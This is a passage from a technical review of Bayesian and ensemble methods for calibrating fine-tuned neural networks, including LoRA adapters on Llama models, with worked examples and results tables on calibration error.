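p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × exp(−E[c(w)])

The base prior p_base is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights for the feature layers and on zero for the head. The cost c is averaged over batches of context inputs:

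c(w) = τ Σₖ fₖᵀ C⁻¹ fₖ

Here fₖ contains the logits for class k on a batch, and τ sets the strength of the requirement. The penalty is zero when every logit is zero, because softmax then gives all classes the same probability. For a single context input, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared logits. For the five retinal logits used earlier (0, −1, 2, 1 and −1), that sum is 7. Doubling the logits, which makes the model more confident, raises it to 28.

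The matrix C = s₁HHᵀ + s₂I accounts for similarity between inputs, where H holds the pretrained features of the batch and s₁ and s₂ are constants. Suppose two context inputs have identical features of length 1, and both constants are 1. Logits of 1 and −1 then receive three times the penalty of logits of 1 and 1. The prior therefore penalizes predictions more heavily when they differ between inputs with similar pretrained features.

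The method approximates the posterior by a distribution q, a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Training maximises

E_q[log p(y | x, w)] − KL(q ‖ p_base) − E_q[c(w)]

The first term rewards fitting the target data. The second keeps q close to the base prior, and the third penalises confident predictions on the context inputs. The prior's normalising constant is impossible to compute, but it doesn't depend on q, so it can be ignored. Each training step runs the network on target examples and context inputs, the latter of which need no labels.

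Rudner and colleagues report significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and semantic shift detection (recognising inputs whose content falls outside the task) on image and text classification. The intensive-care study found a large gain in selective prediction but not in calibration.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Lechuga López and colleagues predicted whether a patient would die in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care measurements and a chest X-ray. They trained on 4,485 patient samples and tested on 1,242. Most of their context inputs were damaged copies of the training data. They added noise to the measurements, removed the start of the time series or reversed it, and cropped, flipped, blurred or inverted the X-rays. They also included 862 undamaged samples in which the X-ray and the measurements matched poorly, according to a separate network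 trained to pair them.

To measure selective prediction, they set aside the most uncertain patients, calculated the AUC for the rest, and averaged the results over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

| Method | AUC, all patients | Selective AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.819 | 0.659 | 3.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 | 3.5% |
| Ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 | 3.5% |
| Bayesian network, uninformative prior | 0.820 | 0.711 | 4.6% |
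| Bayesian network, uncertainty-aware prior | 0.835 | 0.857 | 4.3% |

The prior changed which patients had the most uncertain predictions. Temperature scaling can't do this in a yes/no task, so its selective AUC is almost the same as the ordinary network's.

However, selective AUC measures how well a model ranks the remaining patients by risk, not its error rate among them. Most patients survive, so the ordinary network's most certain predictions are probably nearly all for patients at very low risk. The AUC among such similar patients can be poor even if few of the predictions are wrong. A model that is also certain about some deaths will score higher. A hospital therefore can't infer from the rise to 0.857 how many errors it would avoid by sending uncertain cases to a doctor.

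The ECE was higher than the ordinary network's, and it was also higher when Lechuga López and colleagues predicted death within three months, six months and a year. For these three predictions, selective AUC rose from 0.54–0.58 to 0.66–0.68. Calibration may have been poor because they chose the training settings by AUC, which doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

The study is also an indirect test of pretraining as a prior. The Bayesian networks started from ordinary networks already trained on the same prediction task, so the gain over the uninformative prior mostly comes from requiring the networks to be uncertain on context inputs.

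### Choosing the width

All of these methods require deciding how much to trust pretraining. The usual approach is to try several prior widths and keep the one that does best on held-out target data, but a held-out tenth of the retinal dataset would include only one or two photographs of mild disease. Choosing the width by accuracy can also leave the probabilities badly calibrated.

Another approach needs no held-out data. It chooses the prior width that maximises the evidence, which is the probability of the target data averaged over weights drawn from the prior. In the one-weight example, a prior variance of v gives the data's estimate a variance of v + 1 around zero. The observed value of 3 is most probable when v + 1 = 3², so v = 8, which gives an interval of 0.8 to 4.5. For large networks the evidence is impossible to compute exactly, so *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep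 Fine-Tuning* (2024) maximises a lower bound on it.

With LoRA, the right prior width also depends on the rank. The prior applies to the entries of the two thin matrices, but the network's behaviour depends on their product. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) shows that each entry of the resulting weight correction has a variance of a²σ⁴/r, where r is the rank, σ² is the prior variance of the matrix entries and a/r is LoRA's usual scaling factor. If a stays fixed, going from rank 8 to rank 32 requires doubling σ² to keep the variance of the correction the same.

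They also estimate the width before any fine-tuning. If the network needs a particular change in its weights, the pretrained model's errors on different examples should be related, because the same change would correct them all. For two examples n and m, the product of the errors should on average be

E[eₙeₘ] ≈ θ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩

Here e is the label minus the pretrained model's probability, g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the adapted weights, and θ is the variance of each entry of the correction. Fitting θ by least squares over all pairs of examples gives the width. Label noise averages out because it is independent between examples. On RoBERTa-large, this gave better NLL and calibration than either a point estimate or choosing the width by the evidence. The pretrained model must already give probabilities for the target classes, so a new head needs its weights set first.

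### Choosing where to demand uncertainty

The uncertainty-aware prior also requires a choice of context inputs, and the intensive-care results depended heavily on it. Using only damaged copies raised the selective AUC from 0.711 to 0.841, while using only poorly matched samples raised it to 0.749. Using the fifth of the training examples with the highest loss gave 0.790. In a version that used only X-rays, the prior brought no gain (0.567, against 0.569 for the ordinary network).

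The context inputs may have hurt the X-ray version's performance. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used random crops and horizontal flips to create additional training images, which teaches a network to give the same answer when an image is cropped or flipped. Lechuga López and colleagues used the same operations to create images on which the network should be unsure. This would be a mistake for retinal photographs, because a mirrored right eye looks much like a left eye, and the prior would then push the network to be unsure about ordinary patients.

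Context inputs can also be too unusual. A model trained to be uncertain about inverted images may still be confident about photographs from a new camera. Photographs from other cameras would be better context inputs, but *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors* (2026) argues that suitable context samples are rarely available in fields with little data, such as medicine.

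*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on the new input, so it doesn't need a fixed set of context inputs. For example, if a patient has a value that never occurs in the training data, the prior allows a wider range of weights for that prediction, which increases the uncertainty. The user doesn't have to guess how future patients will differ, but still has to specify which weights are plausible for a patient unlike any in the data.

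## Bayesian inference over low-rank adapters

A prior helps quantify uncertainty only if we can compute the posterior, which nobody can do for all the weights of a large language model. A Gaussian posterior over a model's 7 billion weights, with every correlation between them, needs a covariance matrix of about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Even storing just one variance per weight doubles the memory. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same model has about 6 million weights, roughly a thousand times fewer, and the frozen weights need no distribution.

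Yang and colleagues give two more reasons to use Bayesian methods during fine-tuning rather than pretraining: target datasets are small, and fine-tuning takes so much less computation than pretraining that there is room for more. Earlier Bayesian work on fine-tuning treated the attention weights as random. These weights control how much each token draws on the others, and the model computes them afresh for every input. For 1,000 training texts of 30 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about a billion attention weights.

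### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, runs after ordinary fine-tuning and estimates how far the adapter's weights could move without fitting the training data much worse.

The starting point is the fitted adapter θ̂, which the method treats as the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Near its peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly quadratic, and a quadratic logarithm means a Gaussian distribution:

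θ ~ N(θ̂, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is the prior's precision, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions on the training data respond to changes in the weights. For a yes/no classifier with one weight it is

F = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)gₙ²

where pₙ is the predicted probability for example n and gₙ is the slope of its logit with respect to the weight. Take 100 training examples with a slope of 1, and λ = 1. If the model's confidence on them is 0.75, F is 18.75 and the posterior variance is 1/19.75 = 0.05. If its confidence is 0.993, F is only 0.66 and the variance is 0.60, twelve times as large. An adapter that has fitted its labels with near-certainty therefore gets a wide posterior, because small changes in its weights barely affect the training loss. This is fortunate, since those are the adapters that tend to be overconfident.

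For 6 million weights, F would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries, so Yang and colleagues simplify it. They ignore all correlations between different layers, counting A and B as separate layers. Within a layer they use a Kronecker approximation:

F_layer ≈ (Σₙ aₙaₙᵀ) ⊗ (average of gₙgₙᵀ)

The vector aₙ is the layer's input, and gₙ is now the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. For an 8 by 4,096 A matrix, the exact block has about 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64. The larger factor is still as big as the pretrained weight matrix, so the method keeps only a low-rank version, which it builds incrementally without storing the full factor. A cruder approximation with one variance per weight and no correlations gave no consistent improvement in ECE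 or NLL.

To turn uncertain weights into uncertain predictions, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear function of the adapter's weights:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ̂(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the logits for input x are Gaussian with mean f_θ̂(x) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ. The last step is to draw many sets of logits from this distribution, apply softmax to each, and average the probabilities. Once the derivatives are known, extra draws add almost no computation because they don't require running the network again.

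The precision λ remains to be chosen. Yang and colleagues pick the value that maximises the evidence, so they need no held-out data.

### A different temperature for each input

For a yes/no question, a formula called the probit approximation shows what the averaging does. If the margin between the two logits has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is about

1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), with T = √(1 + πv/8)

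This is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input. For a mean of 5, a variance of 50 gives a T of 4.54 and a probability of 0.75, while a variance of 5 gives a T of 1.72 and a probability of 0.95. Ordinary temperature scaling would give both inputs the same probability.

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on photographs from one camera and then buys another. If the model's predictions on the new photographs depend on directions in weight space that the old photographs did not constrain, the predictions have a larger variance and the model's confidence drops, even without labelled photographs from the new camera. But the formula does not measure accuracy on the new photographs. Whether confidence drops by the right amount depends on the prior, which sets the variance in the unconstrained directions.

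T is never below 1, so in a yes/no task averaging can only lower confidence and can't correct an underconfident model. Averaging also can't change the answer, but it can change which predictions have the lowest confidence, and therefore which cases the clinic sends to an expert. With more than two classes, the answer can occasionally change. For those tasks, Yang and colleagues found sampling considerably better than the probit approximation, possibly because the approximation ignores correlations between logits.

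### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, now an old model. The table gives ECE and NLL after 5,000 training steps. "Last layer" means the method was applied only to the adapter weights in the output layer.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Three models averaged | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
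| WinoGrande, small | 31.2% / 3.15 | 24.7% / 2.46 | 22.8% / 0.98 | 2.1% / 0.60 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 23.0% / 1.51 | 17.9% / 1.18 | 22.6% / 1.45 | 7.4% / 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4% / 1.26 | 9.9% / 0.83 | 11.6% / 0.87 | 5.4% / 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1% / 0.99 | 13.3% / 0.87 | 15.8% / 0.97 | 6.4% / 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0% / 0.35 | 3.5% / 0.34 | 4.0% / 0.35 | 2.1% / 0.34 |

The correction hardly changed accuracy, which went from 67.4% to 67.3% on the small WinoGrande set. A model with the same accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.673 on every question would have an NLL of 0.63. The corrected model's NLL was slightly better, at 0.60, so it must have had some ability to tell easier questions from harder ones.

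Laplace-LoRA has only a small advantage over temperature scaling. Yang and colleagues used a held-out fifth of the training data to choose either a temperature or the precision λ. On the small WinoGrande set, temperature scaling cut the NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA cut it to 0.66. Laplace-LoRA's NLL was lower on all six datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05. Its ECE was lower on five, but on ARC-Challenge it was 7.5%, against 4.6% for temperature scaling. Most of the improvement on questions like those in the training data thus comes from shrinking the logits overall, which a single temperature can do. The stronger argument for Laplace-LoRA is that it also works without held-out data.

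On the medium WinoGrande set, the last-layer version had barely reduced ECE when λ was chosen using the evidence. When λ was chosen on held-out data instead, ECE fell from 24.9% to 3.8%, lower than for the whole adapter. The two experiments used different stopping points, but the result suggests that the last-layer version had failed mainly because of a poor λ, not because it ignored the other layers.

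Yang and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on professional and university subjects. With λ chosen using the evidence, ECE fell from 34.2% to 15.8% on computer science and from 35.2% to 24.7% on law, but remained high. On engineering, law and health, the corrected model had an NLL of 1.50 or more, worse than the 1.39 from giving all four options equal probability.

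### Learning the variances during training

Laplace-LoRA has to work with whatever adapter ordinary training found. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the spread of the weights while they fine-tune. BLoB stands for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, and it works as follows:

1. Give each entry of the matrix A its own mean Mᵢⱼ and standard deviation Ωᵢⱼ. Leave B as an ordinary matrix.
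2. At each training step, draw a random A from these distributions and compute the loss on a batch of examples.
3. Adjust the means, the standard deviations and B by gradient descent.
4. To predict, draw ten versions of A, run the network with each, and average the probabilities.

The loss adds a penalty to the cross-entropy. Apart from a constant, and before a reweighting that BLoB applies in training, the penalty is

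(‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²) / (2σ²) − Σ log Ωᵢⱼ

where σ is the standard deviation of the prior on A. The term −log Ωᵢⱼ grows without limit as a standard deviation shrinks, so the noise can't disappear. If the data don't constrain an entry at all, the penalty is lowest at Ωᵢⱼ = σ, and the entry keeps the prior's full width. Where noise would spoil the answers on training examples, the cross-entropy pushes the standard deviation down.

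BLoB adds no noise to B because LoRA initializes B at zero, and noise in both matrices would disturb the pretrained model from the first step. BLoB also randomly flips the signs of the noise for each example in a batch, so the examples don't all share the same noise sample.

Wang and colleagues report results with ten draws and with only the means. Using only the means ignores the learned noise at prediction time. The table shows ECE on Llama 2.

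| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | BLoB, means only | BLoB, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 29.8% | 20.6% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 20.6% | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| BoolQ | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Between 39% and 53% of the reduction occurred without averaging. Training with noise and a penalty evidently makes the adapter less overconfident, and averaging then lowers confidence further. The means alone were also slightly more accurate than averaging on most datasets, for example 70.9% against 69.1% on the small WinoGrande set.

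On questions far from the training task, BLoB had no clear advantage. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, its ECE on college physics was 18.3%, compared with 29.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.5% for an average of three models and 13.9% for Laplace-LoRA.

Wang and colleagues had less success with Laplace-LoRA than its inventors. Using the same settings on every dataset, they got an ECE of 4.2% on the small WinoGrande set but 33.3% on ARC-Easy, far worse than the uncorrected model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 80%, so overconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most 20%. The corrected model must therefore have been badly underconfident, which suggests that the posterior was much too wide. On ARC-Challenge, the method failed until they used separate settings for that dataset. A rival team's reimplementation isn't a neutral test, but it shows that Laplace-LoRA can leave a model either overconfident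 or underconfident.

BLoB needs a standard deviation for every entry of A, which is 32,768 numbers for a matrix of 8 by 4,096. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ScalaBL, which needs only eight. It places a short random vector s between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

ScalaBL learns a mean and a standard deviation for each of the r entries of s, jointly with A and B, using the same method as BLoB. Samplawski and colleagues draw one sample per training step.

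The saving limits how the noise can change the layer's output. Each entry of s scales one of the adapter's r directions. If A maps an unfamiliar input to values near zero, changing s has almost no effect, so this layer adds almost no uncertainty for that input. BLoB puts the noise in A itself, so such an input can still produce varied outputs.

### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Many users download an adapter that someone else has trained. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, turn such an adapter into a distribution without computing any gradients:

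1. Rewrite the product BA so that the columns of B are perpendicular to each other, with lengths d₁ to d_r. This doesn't change the model.
2. Add random noise to row i of A, with standard deviation s/dᵢ. Multiplying by B cancels the dᵢ, so the full weight matrix receives noise of the same size s in each of the r directions.
3. Take 500 training examples and search for the largest s that changes their NLL by no more than 0.3%. The search halves the range of possible values each time and stops after at most five rounds.
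4. Predict by averaging ten draws, as in BLoB.

The method treats weights as plausible if they fit the training data almost as well as the fitted ones. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex near the fitted adapter, finding the largest acceptable s is equivalent to balancing the fit to the data against a distance from a prior. But this prior is centred on the fitted adapter, so it isn't a belief held before seeing the target data. The balance also depends on the 0.3% tolerance, which plays the role of the prior's width.

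A fixed relative tolerance is very strict for an overfitted adapter. If a yes/no classifier has a margin of 5 on every training example, its training loss is 0.0067, and letting that loss rise by 0.3% allows a margin variance of only about 0.006. Confidence on a new case with the same margin mean and variance would stay at 0.993. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerance can be larger for overfitted adapters.

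Their results on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 fit this pattern. The table gives ECE before and after adding noise to two kinds of adapter, one from ordinary fine-tuning and one made of BLoB's means. The last column gives ECE for the full BLoB, which uses its own learned standard deviations.

| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | BLoB's means | Full BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4% → 11.6% | 12.4% → 6.5% | 5.4% |
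| ARC-Easy | 7.0% → 5.1% | 4.9% → 2.4% | 2.7% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 13.8% → 10.0% | 9.4% → 3.8% | 4.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% → 7.2% | 6.4% → 2.7% | 2.9% |

The search cut calibration error by just over a quarter for the ordinary adapter and by about half or more for BLoB's means, which were less overfitted to begin with.

A single noise scale also did about as well as BLoB, which learns tens of thousands of standard deviations per matrix. Shi and colleagues tried two other ways of distributing the noise over the weights, with similar results. On these datasets, the overall amount of noise seems to matter much more than how it is distributed. This casts some doubt on the claim that a posterior captures which directions the data do not constrain.

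### Bayesian-LoRA

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random but control each through a much smaller matrix U, which has 9 rows and 9 columns in their main experiments. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw the entries of U from independent Gaussians.
2. Pass them through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function that can bend a Gaussian into another shape.
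3. Compute the mean of A as T₁UT₂, where T₁ and T₂ are learned projection matrices that expand U to the size of A. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise.
4. Do the same for B with its own U, form the product BA, and run the network.
5. Update everything to improve the fit to the data, with penalties that keep U close to its prior and stop the added noise from vanishing.

This adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million. If U has a single fixed value and the noise vanishes, the method reduces to ordinary LoRA. Lin and colleagues confirmed this on OpenBookQA, where a version with almost no randomness had an ECE of 9.8%, the same as ordinary LoRA, compared with 5.7% for the full method. Removing only the flow left ECE almost unchanged at 5.8% but reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0%.

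On Llama 2, with four draws per prediction, ECE on the small WinoGrande set fell from 30.8% to 4.9%, compared with 7.8% for Laplace-LoRA with a held-out λ and 9.4% for BLoB. On the medium set it fell to 3.0%, level with BLoB. But both older methods had a lower ECE on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. The NLL on the small WinoGrande set was 0.79, higher than the 0.69 from assigning 50% to each option. Some wrong answers must still have received extreme confidence, which barely affects ECE when such answers are few.

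The comparison is also flawed because Lin and colleagues trained their models with label smoothing of 0.1, while most of their figures for rival methods match those in the earlier papers, which describe no smoothing. Part of the difference may therefore come from smoothing rather than the posterior.

They also tested larger models on competition mathematics. For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, ECE over the written-out reasoning fell from 12.2% to 5.8%. Laplace-LoRA reached 7.1% and temperature scaling 10.7%. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, ECE fell from 9.0% to 6.3%. Accuracy didn't drop in either case.

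Their tests under distribution shift let us check whether an input-dependent correction beats a single temperature where it should help most. All the models were versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, and the table gives their ECE on other subjects.

| Test questions | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.3% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
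| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 5.5% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Computer science | 16.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Engineering | 16.1% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 20.4% |
| Law | 22.7% | 23.9% | 25.3% | 16.5% |
| Health | 17.4% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 12.9% |

Laplace-LoRA was clearly better than temperature scaling on the two sets of school science questions, which are close to the training task. On the more distant subjects, the two methods did about equally well in law and health, and the gap in computer science and engineering was smaller than the variation between runs of temperature scaling. In theory, Laplace-LoRA's variance should grow on unfamiliar questions and lower confidence more than a temperature would, but in these results it didn't grow enough. Bayesian-LoRA did better than Laplace-LoRA in law, health and computer science, but worse than both other methods in engineering.

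### The last layer and the activations

Restricting the posterior to the last layer makes it much smaller and avoids most of the gradient calculations, but it leaves out uncertainty about the network's features. If two photographs from different cameras have the same features, each sample of the last layer's weights produces identical logits for both.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, leave all the weights fixed and put the uncertainty in the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Their method, GAPA, runs the training inputs through the network once and stores the values that enter a chosen layer's nonlinear function, compressed into a smaller set of representative points. For a new input, it measures how far the corresponding values are from the 50 nearest stored points. With a single stored point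 at distance d, the variance of the activation would be

c²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where the constants c and ℓ come from simple statistics of the stored values. The variance is zero at the stored point, 63% of its maximum at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. GAPA then carries these variances forward to the logits with simple rules. A layer that multiplies by a weight w, for instance, multiplies the variance by w².

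GAPA needs no labels, gradients or retraining, and it leaves the mean logits unchanged. But without labels, its variance can only reflect how unusual an input is, not how often the model is wrong on familiar inputs.

GAPA raised the AUC for distinguishing between handwritten digits and pictures of clothing from 0.92 to 0.96, but ECE on ordinary digits worsened from 0.5% to 1.6%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA separated everyday objects from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.953, against 0.934 for a last-layer Laplace method. The Laplace method had the better NLL on ordinary test images, 0.213 against 0.230.

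Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and used its uncertainty to distinguish Wikipedia text from general web text. With about 1,000 or more stored points, GAPA did better than temperature scaling, even with the temperature chosen on the test data. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimate of the Fisher matrix was close to zero, which left the posterior about as wide as the prior regardless of the training data. The study used only frozen networks, so GAPA's effect on the calibration of a LoRA-adapted model is unknown.

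### What a posterior over the adapter leaves out

A posterior over the adapter treats the 7 billion pretrained weights as known, so models sampled from it can differ only in ways that a rank-8 correction to the chosen layers allows. If the pretrained model makes an error that this correction can't fix, all the samples will share it, and their agreement will look like certainty.

Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and the training-free method also describe only the region around one fitted adapter. Another training run might reach a separate solution that fits equally well, and a single Gaussian can't represent both. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the local Gaussian still gave much better calibration than averaging three separately trained models, with an ECE of 2.1% against 24.7% on the small WinoGrande set. Averaging overconfident models leaves confidence high where they agree, whereas a wide Gaussian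 lowers it on every question, much as a high temperature does. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that the Gaussian describes the posterior more accurately.

The width of the posterior depends largely on a chosen setting: λ in Laplace-LoRA, the prior's standard deviation in BLoB, and the tolerance in the training-free method. The failed run on ARC-Easy shows how far off a poor value can be. Held-out labels provide the most direct check, but anyone who has them can also use them to fit a temperature. Credible intervals from these posteriors lack the coverage guarantee of a confidence interval.

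### When the linear approximation holds

Laplace-LoRA depends on one further assumption, that the logits are nearly linear in the adapter's weights over the width of the posterior. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study a related question, namely whether a model stays close to its linear approximation throughout fine-tuning. They add a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, with strength λ (which here isn't the precision in Laplace-LoRA). For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove that after training time t the weights have moved by at most

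2L · E₀ · (1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

where E₀ is the size of the pretrained model's errors on the training data and L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the bound never exceeds 2L·E₀/λ. A second theorem limits the gap between the outputs of the real model and those of the linear one, but that limit keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is strong.

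They then fine-tuned RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA and cross-entropy, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. On a grammar task, a penalty of 10 reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 with no real change in accuracy. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the same penalty reduced it only from 0.54 to 0.43. If these are averages per example, 0.54 is about the divergence between a forecast of 0.97 and one of 0.5. The results therefore only partly support the paper's title. A penalty brings fine-tuning closer to the linear model, but on the second task the approximation was poor at every penalty strength that preserved accuracy.

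Rahimi Afzal and colleagues linearize the network around its starting weights, while Laplace-LoRA linearizes it around the fitted adapter. The difference matters for LoRA in particular because B starts at zero, so a small change in A has no effect on the output and the linear model can learn only through B. At the fitted adapter, changes to either matrix can affect the output. Laplace-LoRA also requires linearity only in the region its posterior covers, not throughout fine-tuning.

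That region may be wide, because many pairs of matrices give the same correction BA. Multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. At rank 8 this gives 64 directions per weight matrix that the training data don't constrain, and the posterior keeps the prior's full width in each. To first order, a step in such a direction has no effect. If B changes by BS and A by −SA, for some 8 by 8 matrix S, the product changes by −BS²A, which is negligible for small steps but not for large ones. The linear model leaves out this change, but running the real network with weights drawn from the posterior would include it. This may be one reason Laplace methods usually predict better with the linearised network than with the real one, a finding that Yang and colleagues cite from earlier work.

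The approximation is safest when the posterior is narrow, either because there are plenty of informative examples or because the prior is tight. When there are only a few hundred examples and the adapter fits them all with near-certainty, the data and the curvature don't keep the posterior narrow, so only the prior can. A user can check the approximation by drawing a few adapters from the posterior, running the real network with each, and comparing the logits with the linear prediction. BLoB, ScalaBL, Bayesian-LoRA and the training-free method don't need this check, because they run the real network on every draw.

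## Ensembles, resampling and confidence intervals

Most of the adapter posteriors describe the region around one fitted solution. An ensemble instead averages the predicted probabilities of several models fine-tuned with different random seeds, and the disagreement among the models estimates epistemic uncertainty. Resampling methods also refit the model many times, but they change the data each time, as a confidence interval requires.

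### Averaging several adapters

Few users can store or load five full copies of a large language model. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) give each ensemble member its own LoRA adapter, while all members share the same pretrained weights. Their 13-billion-parameter model takes up 25 GB on disk and loads onto a GPU in about 6 seconds. A rank-8 adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in 0.1 seconds.

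Five adapters were fine-tuned for 20 passes on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaging their predictions usually gave better accuracy and ECE than using a single adapter. The table shows the averaged predictions.

| Target dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 6% | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 7% | 0.58 |
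| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 9% | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 19% | 1.46 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 28% | 2.72 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 411 | 41% | 40% | 4.04 |

On the two smallest datasets, the ensemble's NLL was far worse than the 1.39 it would get by assigning equal probability to all four options. On science and engineering, the ensemble was right 41% of the time, with an average confidence of about 80%. Every member had trained long enough for its logits to grow, and averaging can't undo that.

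Very strong weight decay on the LoRA matrix B stopped the rise in NLL. At the strongest setting, each training step shrinks B by 5%, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. The weight decay often reduced accuracy somewhat. Combining it with the ensemble consistently gave the best NLL.

### Adapter ensembles on images

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) trains all the adapters at once on a shared frozen network and compares this with ensembles of fully fine-tuned copies. The comparison covers everyday objects (CIFAR-100, 16 ensemble members), skin lesions (16 members), photographs of 5,089 species (iNaturalist, 4 members) and film reviews (8 members). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

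| Model | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | iNaturalist | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned network | 76.6% / 14.5% | 84.1% / 13.9% | 42.6% / 29.3% | 92.5% / 6.4% |
| The same with test-time dropout | 77.1% / 5.5% | 83.7% / 9.9% | 47.5% / 20.6% | 84.9% / 6.1% |
| Fully fine-tuned ensemble | 79.8% / 10.0% | 85.8% / 10.5% | 49.6% / 19.9% | 93.2% / 4.7% |
| One LoRA model | 79.6% / 1.4% | 83.2% / 8.5% | 47.7% / 9.6% | 91.6% / 5.9% |
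| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% / 3.5% | 88.0% / 3.7% | 49.3% / 4.5% | 92.7% / 3.8% |

Much of the LoRA ensemble's advantage comes from LoRA itself. On all three image datasets, a single LoRA model was better calibrated than an ensemble of fully fine-tuned networks. On CIFAR-100, averaging the LoRA models raised the ECE from 1.4% to 3.5%, because the single models were already slightly underconfident and averaging raised accuracy more than confidence. The NLL still fell, from 0.67 to 0.59, and temperature scaling removed nearly all of the remaining calibration error.

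The skin-lesion results may be too favourable. Mühlematter and colleagues split the data by image without grouping photographs of the same lesion or patient, so near-duplicates of some test images may have been in the training set.

Sharing the frozen network saves memory but not training time. When making predictions, the 16-member LoRA ensemble needed about a ninth of the memory of 16 full copies and ran more than five times as fast on one GPU. An epoch of training took about half an hour for both, because every example still has to pass through the network once per member.

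Test-time dropout takes less compute to train than an ensemble because it needs only one model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting. Leaving it on for predictions produces a different answer on each pass, and the user can average these answers. It reduced ECE on all the image datasets, but on film reviews it lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and barely improved calibration. With the 13-billion-weight language model, Wang and colleagues found that five dropout passes were only marginally better than a single ordinary prediction. All the passes use weights from the same training run, so they are likely to share many errors.

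### Why members may agree too much

Averaging helps only as far as the members' errors differ. If each of n members has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Five members reduce the variance to 0.44σ² when ρ = 0.3, but only to 0.92σ² when ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, adding more members cannot bring it below 0.9σ².

Fine-tuned networks start from the same pretrained weights, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than those of networks trained from scratch, which start from different random weights. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of fine-tuned reward models, which score how much people would like a text. They gave each member a different random half of the data and still got disappointing results, which they attributed to the shared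 pretrained model.

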